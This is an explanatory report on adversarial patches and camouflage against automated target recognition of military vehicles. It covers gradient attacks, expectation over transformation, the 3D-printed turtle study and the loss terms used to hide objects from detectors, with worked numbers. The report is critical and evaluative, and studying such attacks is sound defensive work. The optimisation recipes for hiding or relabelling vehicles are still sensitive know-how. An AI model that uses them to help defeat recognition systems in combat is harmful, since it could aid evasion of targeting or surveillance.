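# Adversarial patches and camouflage against automated target recognition of vehicles

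## How image-based target recognition works and how it can be fooled

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and labels them. The sensor may be an ordinary video camera on a drone, a thermal camera or a radar, and the label may be as broad as "vehicle" or as narrow as one type of tank. Modern ATR for camera images relies mostly on neural networks, which learn to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled pictures. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a person with the right information can compute a change to a picture that leads these networks to a wrong answer, even when the change looks trivial to a human. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Some adversarial examples take the form of a printed sheet or a coat of paint, which raises the question of whether a pattern on a vehicle could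 cause ATR software to label an enemy vehicle as friendly or fail to detect it.

Much of the worry about fooling target recognition goes back to a 3D-printed turtle whose surface pattern caused an image-recognition model to label it a rifle. Some people infer that an enemy tank could be made to pass as a friendly one. They may be right, but the two cases differ in the kind of model, the distance, the attacker's knowledge and the error that would help the attacker, and each of these differences needs its own evidence.

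### What ATR does and where it runs

An ATR system has to separate a vehicle from the trees, roads and buildings around it, assign it a broad class such as truck or tank, and then, if the image has enough detail, identify the specific type. Each step needs more pixels than the one before. A dozen pixels may be enough to show that something is on the road, but telling two similar tanks apart may require enough pixels to show the shape of the turret.

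One main use of ATR is analyzing surveillance imagery. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study of attacks on US military systems, assumed that people can look at only a small percentage of the material, so software must go through it first. The other is terminal guidance, in which a small attack drone steers itself over the last part of its flight.

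In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes a collection of 5 million labelled battlefield frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aircraft. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, the ministry says, detects 70% of enemy targets in real time. An earlier ministry page, *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, gave the same rate for vehicles and equipment, and a detection time of 2.2 seconds for a single item. The 70% is hard to interpret because the newer announcement gives no false alarm rate. Taken at face value, it means the software misses three targets in ten before anyone tries to deceive it. A test of an adversarial pattern therefore has to measure how often the same software misses the same vehicle without the pattern.

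The ministry's frames are also used to train drones that correct their own course after an operator has picked the target, and unmanned systems that search an assigned area for targets themselves. Only the first kind has worked at scale so far, according to the news site Meduza (2026), which summarised a *New York Times* investigation. The investigation also described Russian drones without antennas that appear to choose their own final targets, one of which killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. With the first kind, a person has already identified the vehicle, so an adversarial pattern can at best break the drone's lock on it, but no person is there to notice the mistake if a pattern fools the second kind.

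### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

A classifier is a model that gives one label to a whole image. For a drone image of a truck on a dirt road, it might output a probability of 0.85 for "truck", with the rest spread over other labels, but it does not show where the truck is. A detector can find several objects in an image, and it draws a box round each and labels it. Zhang and colleagues regard attacks on detectors as the more relevant threat in military operations, since a surveillance frame may contain ten vehicles or none.

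Many detectors work by scoring a large number of candidate boxes. For each box the model computes an objectness score, its confidence that the box contains any object at all, and a separate set of probabilities for the possible labels. Suppose the box round the truck has an objectness score of 0.90 and a probability of 0.80 for "truck". Multiplying the two gives the box a confidence of 0.72. The box round the shed has an objectness score of 0.60 and a probability of 0.50 for "truck", so its confidence is 0.30. The operator sets a confidence threshold, say 0.50, and the detector reports only the boxes above it: the truck appears on the screen and the shed does not. (Some newer designs have no separate objectness score and rank boxes by their label scores alone, but they apply a threshold in the same way.)

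In a hiding attack, a pattern that cuts the truck's objectness score from 0.90 to 0.55 lowers its confidence to 0.44, and the truck disappears from the screen even though "truck" is still the most probable label. A relabelling attack leaves the objectness score high and shifts probability from "truck" to another label. Any threshold is a compromise between missed vehicles and false alarms. Lowering it to 0.25 would bring back the hidden truck, but the shed would also appear as a truck.

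Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with mean average precision (mAP). A prediction counts as correct only if the box fits the object closely enough and the label is right. For each label, the scoring program ranks the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the average of precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all labels. If there is only one truck to find and its box ranks above the shed's, precision is 1 when the program reaches it, so average precision is 1. If a pattern lowers the truck's confidence to 0.20, the shed's box ranks first, only one of the first two boxes is correct, and average precision falls to 0.5. If no box fits the truck, average precision is 0.

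The hiding attack above lowered the truck's score from 0.72 to 0.44. The truck still ranks first, so average precision stays at 1, but at a threshold of 0.50 the operator no longer gets a warning of it. mAP can also overstate an attack's effect, because ill-fitting boxes lower it even when they would still show a gunner roughly where to look. A drop in mAP is evidence that a pattern disturbs a detector, but the share of vehicles missed at a stated threshold is closer to what a soldier would want to know.

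### How an attacker computes the pattern

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies and combines pixel values. Training begins with poor weights and a measure of error called the loss, written L. For each training picture x with correct label y, the training program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w, which is a list of how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

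$$w_{new} = w - \eta \, \nabla_w L(w, x, y)$$

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. An attacker uses the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and changes the picture, in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{new} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w, x, y))$$

The gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each effect, up or down, and ε is how much each pixel may change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published this one-step method, called the fast gradient sign method, in 2014. The principle also applies to other sensors. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on recognising targets in radar images, describes attacks in general as a search for input changes that maximise the model's loss.

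A toy model shows how changes too small to notice can fool a classifier. Suppose a linear classifier takes a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the 10,000 products and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. Half the weights are +0.001 and half are −0.001, and a picture of a truck has a total of +20. An attacker changes every pixel by 3 levels, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.003, but together they lower it by 30, to −10, and the classifier no longer labels the image "truck".

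If someone added or subtracted the same 3 levels at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.3, a hundredth as much. Good experiments therefore include a control, an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same place. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether the optimisation caused the effect or whether covering part of the vehicle with anything would have worked as well.

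The attacker can also make large changes to a small number of pixels. In the same toy model, a square of 20 by 20 pixels takes up 4% of the image. Changing each of its 400 pixels by 100 levels lowers the total by 40, from +20 to −20. Anyone can see the square, but it fools the model and can be made as a physical object, which is a great practical advantage. Zhang and colleagues consider it unlikely that an enemy could inject noise into a remote sensor, and they note that an intruder with access to the network behind it could do more destructive things than alter pixels. They conclude that the attacker has to change the scene itself, with stickers, paint or reflective surfaces. An optimised pattern is called an adversarial patch if it is confined to one area, and adversarial camouflage if it covers most or all of an object's surface.

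Real networks are not linear, so the gradient is reliable only for small changes. Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. They can also optimize a quantity other than the original loss. To hide a truck from a detector, they can lower the objectness score the detector gives it, and to have the truck classified as something else, they can lower the loss for the label they want.

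Defenders can use the same calculation. In adversarial training, which *ARMOR* calls particularly effective, the training program generates adversarial examples and adjusts the weights until the model labels them correctly. The model often has to be larger to stay accurate, which makes it slower or more expensive to run. That is a constraint on a small drone; the computers investigators found in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Better models have not eliminated the problem. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, still describes neural networks as "highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks".

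### How much the attacker knows

The formula for the attack contains w, the weights of the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model completely and can calculate the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target model and has to train a substitute, compute a pattern against it, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

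In a small software experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge about the target helps an attacker. They trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, until it labelled 73% of clean test pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, each time with different knowledge of the classifier.

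| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing at random among ten categories would give 10%, so the white-box attack left the model slightly worse than chance. More surprisingly, an attacker who had to collect separate training data and guessed the architecture wrongly still caused most of the drop in accuracy. Blurring the substitute model's training pictures, to imitate a different sensor or resolution, raised accuracy after the attack only from 18% to 20%.

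These figures do not carry over directly to ATR because the target was a small classifier, the attack could alter every pixel, and the altered images did not have to be printed or photographed. Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary by case and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the exercise on the models it uses.

In war the attacker's knowledge probably lies somewhere between the two extremes, and captured equipment can add to it. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said that the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. Experts could view the terrain images it stored for navigation and examine code that they said showed which kinds of targets the drone had learned to attack. An unencrypted computer is also an obvious place to look for the recognition model's weights, but Meduza does not report that the experts recovered them.

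A side that fears such a loss could keep spare models and swap them in. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the defender splits the training data among several models. Three models each trained on a third of the data were less accurate under the black-box attack (10–12%) than one model trained on all of it (18%).

### Digital tests, physical tests and operational use

Claims about adversarial patterns can rest on three levels of evidence. In a digital test, software inserts the pattern into images. In a physical test, people make the pattern and photograph it. In operational use, someone uses the pattern against a fielded system in real operations.

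A picture's appearance doesn't reliably show whether an attack was tested digitally or physically. The Carnegie Mellon method uses an image generator to restyle vehicles in real photographs. Its output can look like a photograph of a painted car, but no car was painted, so results on these images are digital. Physical tests also vary widely in realism. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra for the US Army's engineering research centre, describes an early example. They altered the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of a Bradley fighting vehicle and a mortar carrier and photographed them with a smartphone. The changes degraded a classifier's performance. The test was physical, but smartphone photographs of scale models leave out most of what makes aerial surveillance difficult.

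Evidence becomes scarce towards the third level. *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), from DARPA, the US military's research agency, noted that most demonstrations took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. In describing its SABER programme, which is to build a team that attacks military AI systems to test them, DARPA said that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, added that no well-developed capability existed for assessing systems already in service. These statements date from the programme's launch, and the lack of operational tests they describe does not show whether fielded systems are safe or vulnerable.

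### From a fooled model to a fooled weapon

A pattern protects a vehicle in war only if several conditions hold at once, so a high success rate on one of them is weaker evidence than it looks. If there were six independent conditions and each held 80% of the time, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time.

An adversarial pattern must keep its effect when it is printed or painted and a camera records it from changing angles and in changing light. It must work on detectors, which score many overlapping boxes, as well as on classifiers. It must also transfer to a model the attacker has probably never seen, work from whichever side the camera approaches, and keep working after the enemy notices it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours, though training people and deploying the change may take weeks.

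The pattern also has to cause the right kind of error, because a tank that the software labels as a truck is still a target. And it has to work at the distance from which the sensor views the vehicle, where a patch that filled a quarter of the frame in the laboratory may shrink to a few pixels.

Even then, the camera model may be only one part of the system. Video gives the software another chance to recognise the vehicle with every frame, and other sensors may detect the vehicle regardless of its paint. In its *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA told prospective attackers that they would have to consider effects on multiple sensors. It was answering a question about a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. A person may also check the software's results. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues used, analysts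 review only what the software has flagged, so they would see a mislabelled tank and might recognise it, but they would not see a tank that the software had missed.

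## The 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle

Before the turtle, there was good reason to think adversarial examples were harmless outside a computer. Someone who edits an image file controls every pixel that reaches the model, but when someone alters a physical object, the distance, viewing angle, light and camera noise also change the pixels. Adversarial images made by the usual methods tended to fail under much smaller changes. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, altered a picture of a tabby cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the correct label.

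In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues attached printed adversarial stop signs to a real one and drove towards it several times with a detector running on the car's camera. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one run it mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary error, and was right in all the others. Because a car takes many pictures as it approaches, they expected a simple majority vote over the frames to be enough protection.

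Their attack suppressed all of the detector's output, including box coordinates, and the pattern was not designed to work from more than one view. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an adversarial example that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Prints that worked from straight ahead

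Printed images had already fooled a classifier a year earlier, under easier conditions. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and computed adversarial versions against Inception v3, a Google classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. They printed these on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. A program used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and crop each picture to its original size, which removed most of the effect of angle and distance.

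Kurakin and colleagues measured the damage with a "destruction rate". They took the images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, then printed and photographed the attacked versions. The destruction rate is the share of these photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. If it labels 10 out of 50 correctly, the rate is 20%. The table gives their results for randomly chosen pictures when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 levels.

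| Attack | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of adversarial prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that was almost perfect on digital images was the weakest once they were printed and photographed. Attacks with many small steps find finer patterns, and printing and photographing remove fine detail first. When the researchers selected only images that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate of the ordinary many-step attack rose from 40% to 60%. They suspected that the most confident errors depended on subtle adjustments that the photograph did not preserve.

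These prints showed that an adversarial example could still work when photographed, but only from one viewpoint, and the accuracy figures count any wrong label as a success for the attack. Kurakin and colleagues had not designed the images to survive printing and photography, and they expected attacks that modelled the camera to do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports that expectation. It repeats the test with an attack that computes its loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the prints, and in many cases accuracy fell to zero. The test used only six pictures, again cropped and straightened. Distortion from the printer was the main obstacle.

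### Optimising for many views at once

A group of MIT students read the claim that changing viewpoints would protect real systems and set out to refute it. "We thought, there's no way that's true!" one of them, Andrew Ilyas, recalled in *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, an article by MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views.

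The attacker first decides which views the pattern has to work in. Each view is a transformation, t, that turns the altered picture or surface x′ into the image a camera would record. One transformation might rotate the object by 10 degrees, darken it slightly and add some noise. The attacker sets a range for each kind of change, and a program draws random combinations from the resulting distribution of views, T.

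An ordinary attack on one image looks for the x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the chosen label y. EOT maximises the average of this quantity over the views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right]$$

The symbol E stands for the average (the "expectation" in the method's name). Suppose a turtle can be seen from only three views, and an attacker is choosing among three patterns. The invented numbers below are the probabilities a classifier gives to "rifle".

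| Pattern | From above | From the front | From the side | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.35 | −2.31 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.72 | −0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.36 |

An attacker who considered only the view from above would choose A, which fails from everywhere else. EOT selects C because its score is closest to zero. B has a slightly higher average probability, but the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so one weak view greatly lowers the score. C also suits the attacker better, because "rifle" has more than half the probability in every view and is always the top label. With B, "rifle" has a probability of only 0.20 from the side, so "turtle" may well come first.

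Without a limit on the change, the optimisation could simply paint a rifle on the shell. EOT therefore limits the average visible difference between the altered object and the original x, comparing the two in the same view:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \varepsilon$$

Here d measures how different the two images look. Athalye and colleagues used distances in a colour space called LAB, where equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences for a human eye. A hard limit is awkward to enforce during optimisation, so in practice they replaced it with a price, λ, on every unit of visible difference. This is the Lagrangian form of the problem:

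$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[-\log P(y \mid t(x')) + \lambda \, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Suppose a change to the shell would raise the average log-probability of "rifle" by 0.5 and add 2 units of visible difference. At λ = 0.1 the penalty for that difference is 0.2, which is less than the gain, so the optimiser favours the change, but at λ = 0.4 the penalty is 0.8 and the optimiser leaves the shell as it is.

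A program cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a new, small batch of random views, calculates the gradient for each, and adjusts the pattern using the average. Brightening one spot on the shell might raise the log-probability of "rifle" by 0.3 from above but lower it by 0.2 from the front and by 0.4 from the side. The average is −0.1, so the program darkens the spot, although this slightly lowers the log-probability from above.

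Drawing fresh views each time matters. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in a short first version of the same paper, tried to make a classifier label a picture of a cat as an oil filter at every zoom level from 1× to 5×. An ordinary attack worked only at 1×. A second attack, which they optimised for 1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×, worked at those five levels but failed between them. EOT, which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, worked throughout it.

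For a solid object the attacker controls the texture, a flat image that wraps round a 3D model, while the classifier receives a picture of the model from some angle. The optimiser needs to know how each point of the texture affects each pixel of that picture. Graphics software is too complicated to differentiate conveniently, so Athalye and colleagues used an ordinary renderer only to find out, for each pose, which texture points appear at which pixels. Once the pose is fixed, the picture is a weighted sum of texture values:

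$$t(x') = Mx' + b$$

M is a large table of weights, nearly all of them zero, and b is the background. Suppose a pixel takes 0.7 of its colour from one texture point and 0.3 from its neighbour, and brightening that pixel by one level would raise the log-probability by 0.010. Then, through that pixel, brightening the first point by one level raises the log-probability by 0.007, and brightening the second raises it by 0.003. Points on the hidden side have no effect in that pose, so other poses determine how to adjust them. Lighting, noise and colour errors are modelled as further simple operations on the rendered picture.

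In the 2018 version of the paper, Athalye and colleagues explain that covering a wider range of views generally takes a larger change to the object, and that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. The change to a turtle has to be small enough that people still see a turtle. The owner of a tank may not mind an obvious pattern, so the size of the change matters less on a battlefield, but the lack of a guarantee matters more because an enemy chooses the view.

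EOT has stayed in use longer than the models it was first used on. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate adversarial patches, still describes it as the common way to prepare a pattern for changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance. *Tex3D* (2026) applies it to the surfaces of objects to mislead AI models that control robots. Printed patches against detectors often rely on it too.

### The turtle and the baseball

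Athalye and colleagues ran all their main experiments on Inception v3, which labels 78% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, and randomly chose the wrong labels they wanted it to give. They began with two digital tests. In the first, they altered 1,000 flat pictures and showed each to the classifier under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, brightness, noise and shifting. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of views and the correct label in 0.9%. It labeled the unaltered pictures correctly in 70.0% of views.

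The second test used five 3D models with 20 chosen labels each, making 100 patterned objects, and tested each object in 100 random poses. The classifier gave the chosen label in 84.0% of poses on average, but the rate for individual objects ranged from 0% to 100%. Most patterns worked very well and a minority failed, some completely. An attacker can tolerate these failures because they show up in simulation, before anyone pays for a print.

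For the physical test, the researchers widened the distribution of views to cover variation from printing and photography. In simulation they halved and doubled the brightness, added camera noise and shifted each colour channel separately, because they had found that colours varied considerably between 3D prints. They then had a turtle and a baseball commercially 3D-printed in full colour, choosing the label "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object, walking round it and moving it up and down.

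| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labelled prints without the pattern in every photograph. The comparison lacked a control pattern, such as random blotches of equal strength. This would normally be a weakness, but it matters little here. Random blotches might well confuse a classifier, but they would be very unlikely to produce the same label, out of 1,000, in 82 photographs of a turtle.

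Many of the images that did not get the target label got a related one. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball was often classified as "coffee" or "bakery". Whether a related label is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. If the aim is for a tank to pass as a civilian lorry, "bus" would work about as well, but "armoured car" would not.

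*Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), the student group labsix's own account, reports that the objects also fooled the classifier in front of backgrounds that should have helped identify them. For example, the baseball was still classified as espresso with a baseball mitt behind it.

The 82% figure describes one turtle with one chosen label, not a general success rate, and the baseball, made by the same method, did much worse. The viewpoints were not a random sample, because they came from people moving around the objects, and the researchers avoid calling them random in the 2018 version. Still, the result answered Lu and colleagues' question, at least for classifiers, by showing that a real object could carry a pattern that made a model assign the attacker's chosen label from most of the angles tried.

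### From 82% to "every viewpoint"

The researchers exaggerated how reliably the turtle fooled the classifier, and others repeated the exaggeration. According to the first figure's caption in their 2017 paper, the classifier takes the turtle for a rifle "at every viewpoint", although the table in the same paper gives 82%. The labsix account repeated the phrase. When the paper appeared at a machine learning conference the next year, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) claimed only that such objects exist and that the method works over a chosen distribution of views, but the stronger claim had already spread. The phrase "no matter what angle" appears in MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, and Vice's *Researcher* has nearly the same words. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of adversarial attacks, still describes the turtle as passing for a rifle "from virtually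 any perspective".

News coverage also altered some numbers and details. Quartz's *There's a glaring mistake in the way AI looks at the world* gave a success rate of more than 90% for the turtle and nearly 100% for the method on printed objects, although the baseball's rate was only 59%. The Independent's *'Vulnerable' AI tricked into thinking a turtle is a rifle* described the printed baseball as a real one.

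For target recognition, the errors about the kind of system matter more. Quartz called the model "object detection AI", but it was a classifier and did not have to locate the turtle in the image. *Why Google’s Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle* (Vanian, 2017) referred to "Google's image-recognition software", which a reader could easily take for a commercial service, but the target was a standard research model with published weights.

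The largest extrapolation came in an article from MIT CSAIL, which suggested that the method could produce a bomb that a classifier would label a tomato, or even "render an object entirely invisible". The MIT group had only changed labels and had not tried to hide an object from a detector. The article also reported the researchers' cautions that they knew of no evidence that anyone was doing this, that 3D printing was tedious and expensive, and that airport scanners use X-rays, which a pattern of colours would not fool. Applying the turtle result to tanks is a similar extrapolation, and thermal cameras and radar present the same problem as X-rays.

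### A known model and an object in the middle of the frame

The attack was white-box. The optimisation used the gradients of Inception v3, the same model that then classified the photographs. Quartz gave generous numbers but stated that the attacker needed to know the target's inner workings.

There is only weak evidence of how other models classified the turtle. Athalye told Vanian that tools from Microsoft and the University of Oxford "also stumbled", but this result is not in the paper, and "stumbled" could mean any mistake. In *Synthesizing robust adversarial examples*, a student's attempt to reproduce the work, Singh photographed the real turtle at a conference and ran six ready-made classifiers on the pictures. For the photograph with listed results, none of the six labelled it a rifle. Five gave other wrong labels (pencil sharpener, comic book, table lamp, bucket and mask), and one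 labelled it a turtle with 3.6% confidence.

This test is weak evidence. One of the six models was a copy of Inception v3, and even that one did not classify the turtle as a rifle. Another labelled both the turtle and an altered picture of a cat as comic books with 100% confidence, which looks more like a fault in preparing the images than an effect of the pattern. Singh lists no results for an ordinary turtle under the same conditions. If the results are meaningful, they suggest that a pattern may still cause errors in models it was not made for, but no longer control which wrong label they give. That could be enough for an attacker who wants a tank overlooked, but not for one who wants it classified as a friendly vehicle.

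The MIT group soon fooled a model whose inner workings it could not see. Morris (2017) reported in *Fortune* that the group had led Google's Cloud Vision service to label a digital picture of four machine guns as probably a helicopter, and one of a group of skiers as a dog. Attacks of this kind generally work by repeatedly submitting altered images and watching how the answers change, which is possible with an online service but not with an enemy's drone. The group had fooled a known model with a physical object and an unknown model with picture files, but had not yet fooled an unknown model with a physical object, which is still difficult. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), better simulation of cameras and light has largely solved physical robustness for patterns on 3D objects, and transfer between models is now the most critical hurdle.

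The views also covered less than "every viewpoint" suggests. The turtle could turn to any angle, but it stayed near the centre of the picture, and the simulated camera distance ran only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a difference of 20%. A drone that spots a vehicle at 2 kilometres and tracks it to within 100 metres closes that distance by a factor of twenty, and patterns tend to lose their effect with distance.

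Finally, the classifier did not have to find the turtle. A person had pointed the camera at it, it took up much of the picture, and the classifier only had to give the picture one label. Lu and colleagues had mainly tested a detector, and they did not regard the matter as settled. Their follow-up, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), tested stop signs that other researchers had designed to fool a classifier. That attack relied on cropping the picture to the sign before classifying it. Two standard detectors, given the whole scene, were not fooled. The group argued that a detector has to search for its own box and cannot place it very accurately, so a pattern has to work for a box that is slightly too high, too wide or off to one side, as well as for every distance, angle and kind of light.

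## Printed patches against vehicle detectors

The turtle still had to look like a turtle, which limited how far the optimiser could change its surface. Brown, Mané and colleagues dropped that limit in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). Their attack completely replaces only one small area of the picture, however conspicuous the result. They pointed out that many systems run without a person checking every input, and that people who noticed a strange sticker might take it for art.

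They also wanted one pattern to work in many pictures. EOT averages over views of a single object, and Brown and colleagues extended the average to different pictures and positions:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P(y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\right]$$

Here p is the patch, y is the chosen label, and A applies the rotation and scaling t to the patch and pastes it into picture x at location l. Each step uses a new batch of photographs, so the patch cannot depend on any particular background. An attacker can compute the patch once and give it to people who have never seen the model.

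In one demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker next to the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests, a picture of a real toaster, used as a control, fooled the classifiers much less often than the optimised patch did.

Brown and colleagues thought the patch worked because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected a detector to find a toaster where the patch was and still find everything else. If so, such a patch on a tank would add an object to the operator's screen without removing the tank, and hiding the tank would require training the patch for a different objective.

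### Why a detector is harder to fool

YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors, divides a picture into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and proposes five boxes of different shapes for each cell. A picture 640 pixels square has 20 × 20 cells, so it has 2,000 candidate boxes. If a truck takes up 160 by 160 pixels, about 125 of those boxes belong to cells on the truck. YOLOv3 uses three grids with different cell sizes, which gives it suitable boxes for both small and large objects.

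Many of these boxes overlap, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest confidence and discards its neighbours. Suppose three boxes round the truck have confidences of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.58, and the threshold is 0.50. The operator sees the first box. If a pattern cuts its confidence to 0.10, the second box takes its place, and the truck is still marked on the screen with a slightly different outline. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) explains that an object disappears only if the attack defeats every box that overlaps it. There may be hundreds or thousands of these boxes, whereas a classifier has only one output to change.

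### The three terms of the objective

Much of the work on hiding vehicles borrows its objective from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. They wanted to hide a person holding a printed square about 40 cm wide from YOLOv2. Their program looks for the patch with the lowest total loss:

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv}$$

The first term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. The other two keep the patch printable and smooth, and the attacker sets their weights, α and β, by trial and error.

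Lowering only the highest score at each step can still suppress many boxes, because the highest box changes during optimisation. For example, once a box scoring 0.72 has dropped to 0.60, another at 0.66 is the highest, and the next step lowers that one. Wu and colleagues instead add up a penalty for every box whose score is above a cut-off, so the optimisation ignores boxes that already score far too low to be reported.

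Thys and colleagues also tried patches that lowered the score for the label "person". At a fixed threshold, the detector still found 78% of people with these patches, compared with 26% with patches that lowered objectness and 87% with a patch of random noise. Lowering the label score tended to make the detector report the person as some other object.

The main drawback of the first term is that the attacker needs a model whose scores and gradients are available. The term also has to suit the model's output. Newer YOLO detectors no longer compute objectness, so *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) minimises the highest label score instead. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, use the same three-term loss on current detectors and on vision-language models, which write out a box's coordinates as text. For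 the vision-language models, the first term is the likelihood that the model starts writing a box.

The second term, the non-printability score, deals with colours that a screen can show but a printer cannot reproduce. For each pixel p of the patch P, it measures the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C of printable colours, and it adds up the distances:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p - c \rVert$$

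Suppose a pixel is pure green, (0, 1, 0) on a scale from 0 to 1 for red, green and blue, and the nearest printable colour is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The distance is √(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.37. Without the penalty, the optimiser might use a green that prints duller.

The drawback is a smaller choice of colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* restricts colour even further by fixing a palette of camouflage colours in advance and optimising only the arrangement of the coloured areas. With these patterns pasted onto pictures of people, the detector's average precision was 0.39 to 0.42, only slightly below the 0.45 it reached with unoptimised patterns in the same colours. The patterns were far more effective when they covered all the clothing of computer-generated people, so a fixed palette may be less of a limitation when the pattern covers a larger area.

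The third term, total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{a_{i,j}^2 + b_{i,j}^2}$$

Here a and b are the differences between the pixel in row i and column j and its neighbours below and to the right. Differences of 0.3 and 0.4 add 0.5 to the sum, and differences of 0.03 and 0.04 add 0.05. Cameras lose fine detail first, so a smoother patch should survive better. The attack will probably be weaker, though, since the optimiser can no longer use the finest patterns.

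In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patterned strips around cars in overhead images and measured the average drop in the cars' objectness scores.

| Weight of the smoothness term | Average cut in objectness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 81% |
| 2.5 | 79% |
| 5.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 54% |
| 40 | 47% |

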